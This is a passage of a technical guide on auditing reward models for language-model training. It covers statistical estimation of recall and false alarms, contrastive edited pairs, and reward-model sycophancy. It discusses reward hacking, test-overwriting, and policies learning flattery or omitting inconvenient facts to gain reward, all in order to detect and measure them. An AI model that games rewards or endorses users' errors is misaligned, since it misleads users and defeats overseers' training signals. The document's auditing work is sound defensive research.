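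Some responses will remain undecidable. Leaving them out tends to make the reward look more accurate than it is, because they are often the hard cases. The auditor can report how many there are and calculate R twice, once with all of them labelled as the behaviour and once with all of them labelled clean. If a grader returns no verdict, the response should count as penalised or unpenalised according to the reward it would receive in training.

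### Why penalised responses alone say nothing about recall

We can measure precision by reading only the responses that the reward penalised and checking whether each one shows the target behaviour. Measuring recall also requires reading responses that the reward didn't penalise, because every miss is among them.

Suppose the policy generates 10,000 responses and the reward penalises 300. Labellers read all 300 and find the behaviour in 240, so precision is 80%. They then read a random 500 of the 9,700 unpenalised responses and find five more cases. Each of the 500 represents 19.4 unpenalised responses, so the estimated number of misses is 5 × 19.4 = 97. Recall is 240 / (240 + 97), or about 0.71. The other 60 penalised responses are clean, out of about 9,663 clean responses in total, so the false-alarm rate is 60 / 9,663, or about 0.6%.

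An auditor who forgot the weighting and pooled the labelled responses would calculate a recall of 240/245, or 98%. Medical statisticians call this error verification bias, because the test result influences who gets a definitive diagnosis. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients in which the correction lowers sensitivity from 91% to 57%. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

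The corrected recall estimate depends on very few cases. If the 500 unpenalised responses had contained four cases instead of five, the estimate would have been 0.76, and with six it would have been 0.67. Allowing for chance in that sample, recall could be anywhere from roughly 0.52 to 0.85. In the example from Cronin and Vickers, finding one missed case instead of two raises corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. Labelling more responses narrows the range, but slowly. If the labellers read 2,000 unpenalised responses and found 20 cases, the recall estimate would still be 0.71, with a range of about 0.62 to 0.79.

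A separate detector model can help the auditor choose which responses to label. Suppose it marks 700 of the 9,700 unpenalised responses as suspicious, and the auditor uses half of the 500 labels on these and half on the other 9,000. If 87 of the 97 misses are in the suspicious group, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about half what it would be if the auditor labelled 500 responses at random. But the auditor doesn't know in advance how many misses are in the suspicious group, and finding none in 250 of the other 9,000 responses is still compatible with 100 or more misses there. The estimate also has to weight the two groups separately, since suspicious responses are over-represented among the labels.

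Some researchers read only the responses that at least one of several detectors flagged, and treat the rest as clean. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, does this and therefore presents its hacking rate as a lower bound. Any recall calculated from such data is relative to what the detectors found between them, so it leaves out cases that all of them missed.

The same sampling can run during training. Cai and colleagues send a random fraction of the answers that their rule-based checker rejects to a small language model. They divide the number of rejections the model overturns by that fraction to estimate how many answers were wrongly rejected in total. If the checker is treated as a detector of wrong answers, this estimates its false-alarm rate. They assume that every accepted answer is correct, so the procedure can't detect misses, which are wrong answers that the checker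 accepts. An auditor looking for misses has to sample the accepted answers.

### Intervals and sample sizes

A rate from a sample needs an interval, a range of true rates compatible with the count. For a proportion p̂ observed in n responses, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Unlike the more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, Wilson's interval does not have zero width when the count is zero, and it remains usable for small samples. These examples treat responses as independent.

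| Penalised | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 150 of 200 responses with the behaviour | R = 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| 15 of 20 responses with the behaviour | R = 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| 3 of 20 responses with the behaviour | R = 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.36 |
| 20 of 400 clean responses | F = 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.08 |

If the signal penalises 150 of 200 cases and 20 of 400 clean responses, R is 0.75, F is 0.05, and J, their difference, is 0.70. The distance from J to its lower limit is the square root of the sum of two squared distances, from R to its lower limit and from F to its upper limit. The upper limit of J uses the opposite limits of R and F, which gives an interval of about 0.63 to 0.76. This is narrower than the interval found by subtracting the limits directly, because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

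The sample needs enough cases of each form. In the two-form example from the previous section, the rare form made up 10% of cases and needed a recall above 0.35. A sample of 200 cases would contain about 20 of that form. If the reward penalised three of them, the interval for its recall would just include 0.35, so the sample would not firmly show that the reward favours the rare form. Estimating a recall near 0.75 to within ten percentage points takes about 70 cases, and estimating it to within five takes about 290.

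Recall may be imperfect even when a sample contains no misses. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n (the rule of three). A miss rate near 5% is therefore consistent with finding no misses in 60 cases. The rule gives a one-sided bound, so its value is slightly lower than the top of a two-sided Wilson interval, which is 6% here.

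The rule also works for a detector that catches nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that the ordering agent's automatic gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. With zero of 23 caught, the upper limit for recall is 13% by the rule of three and 14.3% by the Wilson interval. In an earlier batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems, a recall of 22% with an interval of 6% to 55%.

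Neither figure shows that the judge failed to notice the problems. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the judge's quality scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about possible faults in 125, but none of these notes caused a failure. The judge also filed 113 of 114 notes about orders and confirmations under "brand voice", because its rubric had no suitable category. An auditor could not have discovered this from the gate's verdicts alone.

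### Several responses to one prompt

The Wilson formula assumes that responses are independent. Responses to the same prompt often aren't, because a prompt that causes one error in the reward tends to cause others.

Xin measured this with 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which four rule-based checkers scored. Within a group, the checkers' errors had a correlation ρ of 0.53. The usual correction divides the number of responses by a "design effect":

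design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

where k is the number of responses per prompt. With eight responses and a correlation of 0.53, the design effect is 4.71, so eight responses carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

Suppose the 400 clean responses in the table came from 50 prompts, eight from each. At the same correlation, they would give about as much information as 85 independent responses, and the interval for F would widen from 0.03–0.08 to about 0.02–0.12. If the 200 responses with the behaviour came from 25 prompts, the interval for R would widen to about 0.60–0.86.

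The correlation will differ for other behaviours and graders. Even in this study it was close to zero for answers with units and about 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of it may reflect differences in difficulty between prompts, as Xin points out, but the interval has to allow for it whatever its cause. Where labels are the main expense, taking one response from each of 400 prompts is usually better than eight from each of 50.

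When several responses per prompt are unavoidable, the auditor can compute a 95% confidence interval with a cluster bootstrap. The auditor draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the responses to each, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated rates is the interval. With only a handful of prompts, the bootstrap is unreliable too.

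### Precision at the policy's actual rate of the behaviour

An auditor who assembles 200 bad responses and 400 clean ones has chosen the prevalence, which is the share of responses that show the behaviour. To find the precision that training will see, the auditor needs the prevalence p among the policy's own responses:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

With R at 0.75 and F at 0.05, precision is about 13% at a prevalence of 1% and about 63% at 10%. At 1%, about seven of every eight penalties fall on clean responses. Precision will therefore fall as training makes the behaviour rarer, even if the detector does not change.

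### Errors in the labels

The calculations so far assume that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that labellers recognise 90% of responses with the behaviour and wrongly mark 2% of clean responses as showing it, which is good by most standards. Suppose also that the reward's true recall is 80%, its false-alarm rate is 5%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'.

| Sample | Measured recall | Measured false-alarm rate |
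|---|---|---|
| Random, 2% show the behaviour | 41% | 5.2% |
| Balanced, 50% show the behaviour | 78% | 11.9% |

In 10,000 random responses, labellers would correctly mark 180 of the 200 real cases, but they would also mark 196 clean responses. More than half of the marked responses would therefore be clean, and the reward would correctly leave most of those clean responses unpenalised. In the balanced sample, labellers mark few clean responses as cases, but the real cases they miss are counted as clean, so each correct penalty on a missed case looks like a false alarm.

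For rare behaviours, the remedy that takes the least labelling is to have a second person check every response that the first one marked, which adds 376 labels in the random sample. If the second labeller makes mistakes at the same rates, independently of the first, and only responses that both marked count as cases, measured recall rises to 78%. Rechecking only the responses on which the label and the reward disagree would favour the reward, because it can correct mistakes that counted against the reward but never those that counted in its favour.

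Mistakes that the labellers share with the reward are more dangerous, because they make recall look too high. If the reward misses 40 of 200 cases and the labellers overlook 30 of those 40, measured recall is 160/170, or 94%, instead of 80%. This can happen when the behaviour is subtle enough to fool both people and graders, or when a language model from the same family as the judge does the labelling. A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure. Cases written so that the auditor knows the answer in advance can reveal the problem if they include subtle forms of the behaviour.

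### Correcting a raw flag rate

Once an audit has estimated R and F, the auditor can use them to estimate how common the behaviour is in a larger set that nobody has labelled. The share of responses flagged is pR + (1 − p)F. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists introduced in 1978:

p = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

If a detector with R = 0.75 and F = 0.05 flags 12% of responses, the estimated prevalence is 0.07/0.70, or 10%. The correction is sometimes negligible because missed cases and false alarms cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in software add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier with 82.5% recall and a 5.8% false-alarm rate. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the corrected estimate was 26.5%.

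*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval for prevalence that allows for uncertainty in the flag rate, R and F. If the 12% flag rate came from 10,000 responses, and R and F came from the 200 cases and 400 clean responses used earlier, the interval is about 7% to 13%. Almost 85% of the variance comes from F, because most responses are clean and an error in F affects all of them. Labelling more clean responses would therefore improve the precision of the prevalence estimate more than labelling more cases would, although a better estimate of recall still requires more cases.

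The formula works badly for rare behaviours. With the same detector, a flag rate of 3% gives a prevalence of −2.9%. Analysts usually replace negative values with zero, but this introduces bias. In simulations for *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), the truncated estimate was too high when prevalence was 5% or less and specificity was 95% or less. A flag rate below F mainly shows that F was too uncertain for this purpose or differed in the new set. Labelling a random sample of the unflagged responses, as in the 10,000-response example, avoids this problem.

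If the labelled responses are a random sample of the same set, prediction-powered inference is usually more precise than Rogan–Gladen. It subtracts the detector's average error in the labelled sample from the flag rate in the large set. Suppose the detector flags 12% of the large set and 11% of the labelled sample, and 9% of the labelled sample really shows the behaviour. The estimate is 12 − (11 − 9) = 10%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays valid when the labelled sample has a different prevalence, as a balanced sample does, provided that R and F are the same in both sets.

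That condition often fails when the responses come from different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used one judge, Mistral Large, to mark biology answers from two models. The judge's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Because the formula divides by J, a small mismatch produces a large error when J is small. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that ranked the less accurate model higher. Training also turns a policy into a different model, so an auditor who applies the early R and F to later responses could report a fall in the behaviour that never happened.

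## Testing the reward with contrastive pairs

A labelled sample can show that a reward penalises 80% of flattering answers, but not that flattery is the reason. If those answers are also longer than the frank ones, the reward may be penalising length, in which case recall will fall once the policy learns to write short flattering answers. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem using film reviews. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that ignores sentiment can still appear to penalise negative reviews for their sentiment.

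The two responses in a contrastive pair are meant to differ only in the behaviour being tested. If the prompt, facts, length and tone stay the same, any difference in score must come from the behaviour. In practice, every edit also changes something else, and most of the work is finding out what.

### Editing one response

In the simplest design, an editor, usually a language model, takes a response from the policy and removes the behaviour if it is present or adds it if it is absent. The reward then scores both versions under the same prompt.

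Editors tend to change more than they should. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by splitting the edit into two steps. The editor, GPT-4o, first lists the words that bear on the attribute in question, then makes its changes around them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure and compares it with simply telling the editor what to add or remove. GPT-5-mini rated the edits from 1 to 10. Edits that removed a behaviour averaged 9.3 with marked words and 8.0 without them, while edits that added one averaged 9.6 with them and 9.4 without. GPT-5-mini was rating its own edits, but GPT-4.1-mini gave similar ratings.

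Even a highly rated procedure can produce edits that change two things at once. In one example from He and colleagues, the behaviour being tested was asking users which type of wave they meant. The editor put this request in place of an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, and the score rose by 2.5 points. Deleting a similar request from another answer to the same prompt lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so some of the larger change may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

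### Scoring one response under two prompts

For behaviours that are reactions to the user, the auditor can keep the response fixed and change the prompt. To test for sycophancy, the auditor uses the reward to score the same wrong answer after a neutral question and after a version of the question in which the user endorses that answer.

Scores from a reward model are not comparable across prompts, and the extra sentence alone could shift every score. The auditor therefore also needs to score a correct answer under both prompts. The numbers below are invented.

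| | Neutral prompt | User endorses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Margin in favour of the correct answer | +1.5 | −0.4 |

The user's opinion moved the margin by 1.9 points, which was enough to put the wrong answer ahead. If the longer prompt had also lowered every score by half a point, the margin would have been the same. Both answers have to make sense under both prompts, which rules out openings such as "Yes, you're right".

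### Separating correctness from style

A wrong answer may score higher than a correct one because the reward doesn't detect the error, or because the answer's style outweighs the error. To tell these apart, an auditor can write four responses to each prompt, one for each combination of correct or wrong content and plain or polished style.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 2.9 |
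| Wrong | 1.2 | 2.1 |

In this invented example, the correct answer scores 0.8 points higher than the wrong one when both have the same style. But polish adds 0.9 points, so a polished wrong answer scores 0.1 points higher than a plain correct one. An auditor who compared only answers in the same style would have missed this.

Some auditors save effort by leaving out the polished correct response and scoring only the other three. Those scores still show that a polished error scores higher than a plain correct answer, but they don't show whether polish also raises the score of correct answers. Here it does, so the policy gets the highest reward by being both correct and polished. The reward therefore still favours correctness on questions the policy can answer, but favours a polished guess on questions it can't.

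### Checking what else the edit changed

When language models rewrite text, they make some changes whatever the instruction. Reber and colleagues showed this by testing whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the openings to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

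The researchers' solution is to rewrite each review twice. The editor rewrites the first rewrite to start with a vowel again, and the auditor compares the two rewrites. Neither has typos and both score −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Across the experiment, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages became increasingly negative. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

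Rewriting twice works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions, and if their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the behaviour. Typo fixes meet the first condition, but the unwanted changes that come with editing for sycophancy might not. An editor may delete a correction when adding flattery, and insert one when removing flattery. The two rewritten versions would then differ in accuracy as well as flattery.

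Another control is an edit that changes the wording but not the behaviour. If removing flattery raises the score by 0.6 points on average and an ordinary paraphrase raises it by 0.4, only about 0.2 is due to the flattery. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing words in chat responses with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of 26 reward models that the better response was better. To control for length, an editor who adds a sentence of flattery to one version should add a neutral sentence of about the same length to the other.

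Auditors should test both removing and adding the behaviour, and report the two effects separately. Removing it measures how it affects the scores of responses that already show it, while adding it measures what the policy could gain by spreading it to clean responses. Reber and colleagues note that the two effects can differ substantially, and He and colleagues accept an explanation for a high score only if adding the supposed cause raises the score and removing it lowers the score. They had GPT-4o choose likely causes from the list of attributes that Jiang and colleagues use, and 19–23% of these passed both tests, depending on the reward model. Of the causes proposed by models they trained for the task, 38–48% passed both.

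The editor's style can also affect the result. GPT-4o wrote every response and rewrite in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, so the pairs test only GPT-4o's versions of each bias. An auditor can have two or three unrelated models and a few people write pairs, then compare the results. If the reward scores the clean response higher in 90% of one writer's pairs and 55% of another's, it probably detects the first writer's version of the behaviour but not the second's.

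Finally, people should check a sample of pairs without seeing the scores. They read the two versions in random order and record which one shows the behaviour and whether the facts, quality or tone also changed. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) automated part of this check in *SEAL*, using a model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. This takes less human work, but two texts can score as very similar even if one contains an extra "not". The auditor should also look at the pairs that fail the check. If most of them involve subtle flattery that runs through a whole answer, the remaining pairs will test only flattery that is easy to edit.

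### Leaving out prompts that the reward cannot judge

A reward model may score "Sydney" above "Canberra" as the capital of Australia whatever the user believes, which is a factual error rather than sycophancy. Auditors can exclude such cases by keeping only the prompts for which the correct answer scores higher in the neutral version.

Suppose the correct answer wins on 150 of 200 neutral prompts. When the user endorses the wrong answer, the correct answer still wins on 105 of those 150, so the opinion seems to have reversed 30% of the results. This is probably too high, because some of the 150 were narrow wins that any change to the prompt might have reversed. To correct for this, the auditor can add an irrelevant sentence to the same 150 prompts in place of the opinion. If that reverses 15 results, the opinion accounts for roughly 30 of the 45 reversals, or 20% of the 150 prompts.

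Irrelevant additions to a prompt can have large effects on a reward model's confidence. Zang and colleagues added a random username to the end of each prompt and found that FsfairX, an openly available reward model, became less confident in the better response. The average drop was half the standard deviation of the individual changes.

The filter helps determine whether the user's opinion causes errors. But the policy will also train on prompts like the 50 that the auditor excluded, so an estimate of how often the reward favours a wrong answer has to include them.

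### Win rates, margins and recall

The usual summary of a set of pairs is the win rate, the share in which the clean response scores higher. The share in which the response with the behaviour scores higher is also worth reporting, because some graders produce many ties. With a win rate of 45%, that second share is 0% if all the other pairs are ties and 55% if none are.

The mean margin is the clean response's score minus the score of the response with the behaviour, averaged over all pairs. Reber and colleagues prove that, under the two conditions above, double rewriting gives an unbiased estimate of the behaviour's average causal effect on the score. That effect is the mean margin with its sign reversed.

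None of these numbers is the recall of a detector with a fixed threshold. In the invented scores below, a response counts as penalised if its score is negative.

| Pair | Clean response | Response with the behaviour | Margin | Higher score | Behaviour penalised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | +0.6 | Clean | No |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | +0.7 | Clean | No |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 | Clean | No |
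| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | +0.5 | Clean | Yes |
| 5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | −2.9 | Behaviour | No |

The win rate is 80%, but only one of the five responses with the behaviour scores below zero, so recall is 20%. One of the five clean responses also scores below zero, so the false-alarm rate is 20% and J is zero. Raising the threshold to 2.5 increases both recall and the false-alarm rate to 80%. The scores differ more between prompts than within pairs, so no single threshold separates the two kinds of response well.

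The right metric depends on how training uses the score. If a score below the threshold triggers a fixed deduction or removes the response from the training data, the auditor needs recall and the false-alarm rate at that threshold. The auditor needs the win rate if the reward model only decides which of two responses is better, as in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

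When the score is the reward, as it often is under PPO or GRPO, the mean margin is the closest measure of the incentive. In the table it is −0.1, so responses with the behaviour score slightly higher on average than those without it, even though they score lower in four out of five pairs. GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within each group, so a margin of 0.5 has more influence on a prompt where the policy's scores barely vary than on one where they vary widely. An auditor can allow for this by dividing each margin by the standard deviation of the policy's scores on that prompt.

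The fifth pair alone turns the mean margin negative. Auditors should read the pairs where the behaviour wins by the largest margins, because they may share a form of the behaviour that the reward fails to penalise. Five pairs are far too few for a real audit. With 80 wins in 100 independent pairs, the 95% Wilson interval for the win rate is 71% to 87%.

### Edits that reverse a preference

Jiang and colleagues edit responses to find out which attributes a reward model is sensitive to. They start with two responses that the model has ranked. For each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, they make the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring one better. They call an edit that reverses the ranking a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which editing that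 attribute reverses the ranking.

The researchers applied this method to three reward models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They started with 500 comparisons from each of three datasets and kept those on which the models agreed. Only one of the models had been trained on the harmlessness dataset. On that dataset, it was most sensitive to harmlessness, whether the response avoided answering, and two related attributes. Its ranking of the attributes also differed from those of the other two models. Since the researchers knew how the models had been trained, this is some evidence that the method works.

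The edits also exposed unwanted preferences. In a conversation about betting on dog fights, the model trained on harmlessness correctly preferred an answer that avoided helping, but it scored that answer even higher after the editor made it disrespectful to the user or added false information. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters also preferred some disrespectful edits.

A flip rate depends on how far apart the two original responses scored, so it is not a detection rate. An edit that lowers a response's score by 1.5 points will reverse a lead of 1.0 but not a lead of 2.0. Edits that don't reverse the preference count as semifactuals, whether they have no effect or move the score in the wrong direction. To audit one behaviour, it is better to compare each response with its own edited version and record the difference in score.

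The method also tests only attributes that somebody has listed. He et al. instead trained a model to describe in free text how high-scoring responses differ from low-scoring ones, then tested the suggested differences by editing responses. Using 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspicious preferences, including repeating details from the user's prompt and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. An auditor could use such a search to find forms of a behaviour that the labelling rule misses.

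### Feature imprints

Revel and colleagues estimate the effects of many features without editing anything. They used hh-rlhf, a dataset from Anthropic of 160,800 pairs in which people had chosen the better of two responses. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted a regression to the scores of a reward model:

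reward = α + β₁ × feature₁ + … + β₁₉ × feature₁₉ + error

Each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 otherwise. The constant α differs for each pair, so the regression compares responses to the same prompt. Each β, which the researchers call a feature imprint, estimates how much its feature adds to the reward when the other labelled features stay the same.

One study compared a reward model trained on hh-rlhf and other data with an earlier version trained only on the other data. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training had therefore shifted the reward towards harmlessness, one of its intended targets. In 26% of pairs, however, the later version still gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected.

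Some of those cases may reflect doubtful human choices. Where both versions of the reward model disagreed with people, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both agreed with people. The language models may also share a bias, and the regression can't distinguish between these explanations.

A feature imprint is weaker evidence of a cause than a good contrastive pair. The regression can only hold constant the features that somebody labelled. If harmless answers also contain fewer typos, and no label records typos, the imprint of harmlessness will include the effect of typos. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed when a different language model did the labelling. The main advantage of feature imprints is that one set of labels covers 19 features and works for any number of reward models. An auditor can use the regression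 to choose which features to test with contrastive pairs.

The researchers similarly used Mistral 7B to rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style, and the later reward model's agreement with human choices fell by three percentage points to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only positive sentiment was significantly linked to these reversals. When the chosen response became less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a reversal rose by 12–13%.

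### Testing many changes at once

An auditor who tests 20 forms of a behaviour at the 5% significance level should expect one false finding even if the reward treats every form correctly. Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change, so by the same reasoning they should expect about 13 false findings from the 260 tests on the chat prompts alone.

Five of the changes affected only the prompt, such as typing errors, odd punctuation or an irrelevant web link. The other five affected only the responses, such as synonyms, translation into another language or added Markdown formatting. The reward model scored a better and a worse response before and after each change. The researchers converted the two scores into the model's confidence that the better response is better:

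confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(better score − worse score))

They then calculated the fall in confidence for every pair. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. To test whether the effect could be due to chance, a program randomly keeps or flips the sign of each fall and recalculates the test statistic, repeating this thousands of times. If a change has no systematic effect, a fall in confidence is as likely as an equal rise, so the real result should look like a typical random one. If c of B random repetitions give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

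The simplest correction for multiple tests, which Revel and colleagues use, is Bonferroni's. It divides the significance level by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the L p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which

p-value ≤ α × k / L

where α is the chosen level. All the tests up to that rank count as findings, and under standard conditions the expected share of false ones among them is at most α.

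Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and five more above 0.2. Without correction, five tests are significant at the 5% level. Bonferroni's limit is 0.005, which leaves two significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first five ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, which leaves four. Zang and colleagues also adjust the limits for prompt changes and response changes separately. If an estimated half of the tests in a group have no real effect, the limits for that group double.

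On chat prompts, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models, slightly more than synonyms did. Changing the prompt did less harm overall. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. These tests did not target an undesired behaviour, but an auditor can use the same procedure with pairs in which the better response lacks the behaviour and the worse one shows it, and then change the prompt or the style.

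Confidence is not always a good substitute for the margin. If a change reduces the margin from 6 to 4, confidence falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. If it reduces the margin from 1 to −1, confidence falls from 73% to 27%. Both changes reduce the difference in reward by two points, and that difference is what matters under PPO or GRPO.

Controlling the share of false findings usually suits an audit better than Bonferroni's correction, because a false finding only leads to an extra follow-up test, while a missed blind spot could let the behaviour spread during training. With either correction, a non-significant result doesn't show that the reward passes. With 20 pairs, a reward could miss a form of the behaviour half the time without any test detecting it. To pass a reward on a form, the auditor needs an interval for how often the reward penalises that form, with a lower limit above the required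 level.

### Testing components and the total separately

Many rewards combine several scores, and a contrastive pair can give different results for one of those scores and for the total. ArmoRM, for example, is a reward model with 19 named outputs, or "heads", that score qualities such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. A small network reads the prompt and gives each head a weight, and the total reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

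Suppose adding a harmful detail to an answer lowers the safety score by 2.0 and raises the helpfulness score by 0.5. If safety has a weight of 0.05 and helpfulness a weight of 0.40, the total reward changes by −0.10 + 0.20 = +0.10. In a set of pairs like this one, the total reward, which the policy trains on, is always higher for the harmful response, even though the safety head always scores the clean response higher.

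In an informal, unreviewed audit of the individual heads, the results also depended heavily on the choice of pairs. On 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, the safety head scored the human-preferred response higher only 52% of the time. On two sets of pairs about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, it did so 87% and 95% of the time. The responses in hh-rlhf differ in many ways, so a preference there may have little to do with safety.

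The verbosity head scored 39% on hh-rlhf and 95% on 200 pairs from another dataset. In those 200 pairs, human ratings of verbosity differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and other ratings differed by at most one. The 39% does not mean that the head was wrong, because an accurate measure of verbosity should differ from human preferences whenever people prefer the less wordy response. However, the heads did not measure exactly what their names suggest. On 200 pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, the safety head identified the more helpful response 71% of the time and the helpfulness head 67%. The gap between them could be chance, but a head that measured only safety should have scored close to 50%.

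Even if every head were good, the total reward could still be bad. Zang and colleagues tested ArmoRM's total reward and found that none of their five prompt changes significantly reduced its confidence on chat prompts, but synonyms and translation did, with effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.50. Tests of the total can't show whether the problem lies in the heads or in the weights. An auditor should test the total to decide whether the reward is fit for training, and test the components to find out what to repair. Tests that change the prompt need extra care with a model like ArmoRM, because a new prompt can change the weights as well as the scores.

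### Edited pairs and the policy's own responses

The main objection to using edited pairs is that, like other written examples, they may be unlike anything the policy would write. An editor that adds flattery to a frank answer may open with an obvious compliment, while the policy may learn to leave out an inconvenient fact. A reward that detects all of the compliments could still miss all of the omissions.

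Reber and colleagues provide some evidence for this concern. They rewrote responses to reverse the sentiment, then rewrote them again to restore it. The scores did not return to their original distribution, which suggests that the edits had changed more than sentiment. Double rewriting corrects the estimated effect for such changes, but the reward still scores text that differs from the policy's. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward's sensitivity to an attribute doesn't show how a model trained on that reward will behave.

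Zang and colleagues tested this last step. They chose five reward models that their audit had rated low-risk and five it had rated high-risk. For each, they used PPO to train one policy on ordinary data and another on data with the audit's changes. GPT-4o then compared the two policies. The higher the reward model's risk in the audit, the worse the second policy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This suggests that sensitivity to edits can predict the results of training. However, choosing models from the two extremes tends to strengthen a correlation, and the study measured general quality, not whether an undesired behaviour spread.

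Contrastive pairs can show whether a behaviour causes a lower score. A random sample of on-policy responses shows recall, which is how often the reward penalises the behaviour in the forms the policy produces. A high win rate on edited pairs therefore can't replace an estimate of recall.

Disagreement between the pair results and the on-policy results can be informative. Suppose recall is 75% and the false-alarm rate 5% on the policy's own responses, but the mean margin on careful pairs is close to zero. The reward is probably reacting to something that usually accompanies the behaviour, such as length, and recall could fall if the policy learns to produce the behaviour without it. If the pairs show a clear penalty but on-policy recall is low, the policy may be using a form of the behaviour that the pairs don't cover, or the behaviour may come with other qualities that raise the score.

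Pairs are more realistic when they start from the policy's own responses. The auditor can take natural cases of the behaviour, have an editor remove it, and then have the editor put it back. If the restored version scores about the same as the original, the editing itself has probably not affected the score much. Pairs made this way also keep whatever else the policy wrote, including errors, which is a drawback for test-overwriting. Removing the trick from a wrong program leaves a program that fails its tests, but the policy's clean responses also include correct programs, so the pair overstates how much cheating raises the reward on average.

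Pairs are also useful for behaviours that the policy rarely shows. Finding natural cases means sampling a great many responses, but an auditor could write 200 pairs in a few days. The pairs can help the auditor identify a feature that may make the reward systematically miss the behaviour, such as a compliment or a particular format. A sample from the policy can then show how common that feature is.

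## Rewards that prefer agreement with a user's error

Sycophancy is a good example for working through a whole audit because researchers have measured it in reward models since 2023, and questions with known answers make it fairly easy to label. For most of this section, a response counts as sycophantic only if it endorses a false belief the user has stated. Responses that correct the user, or agree with a user who is right, are clean.

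### The early evidence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. To look for a cause, the researchers studied the human choices that reward models learn from. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from the hh-rlhf dataset for 23 features, then used a regression on those labels to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of a response being chosen. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

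They next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which they call a preference model. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt had three kinds of response: a short correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

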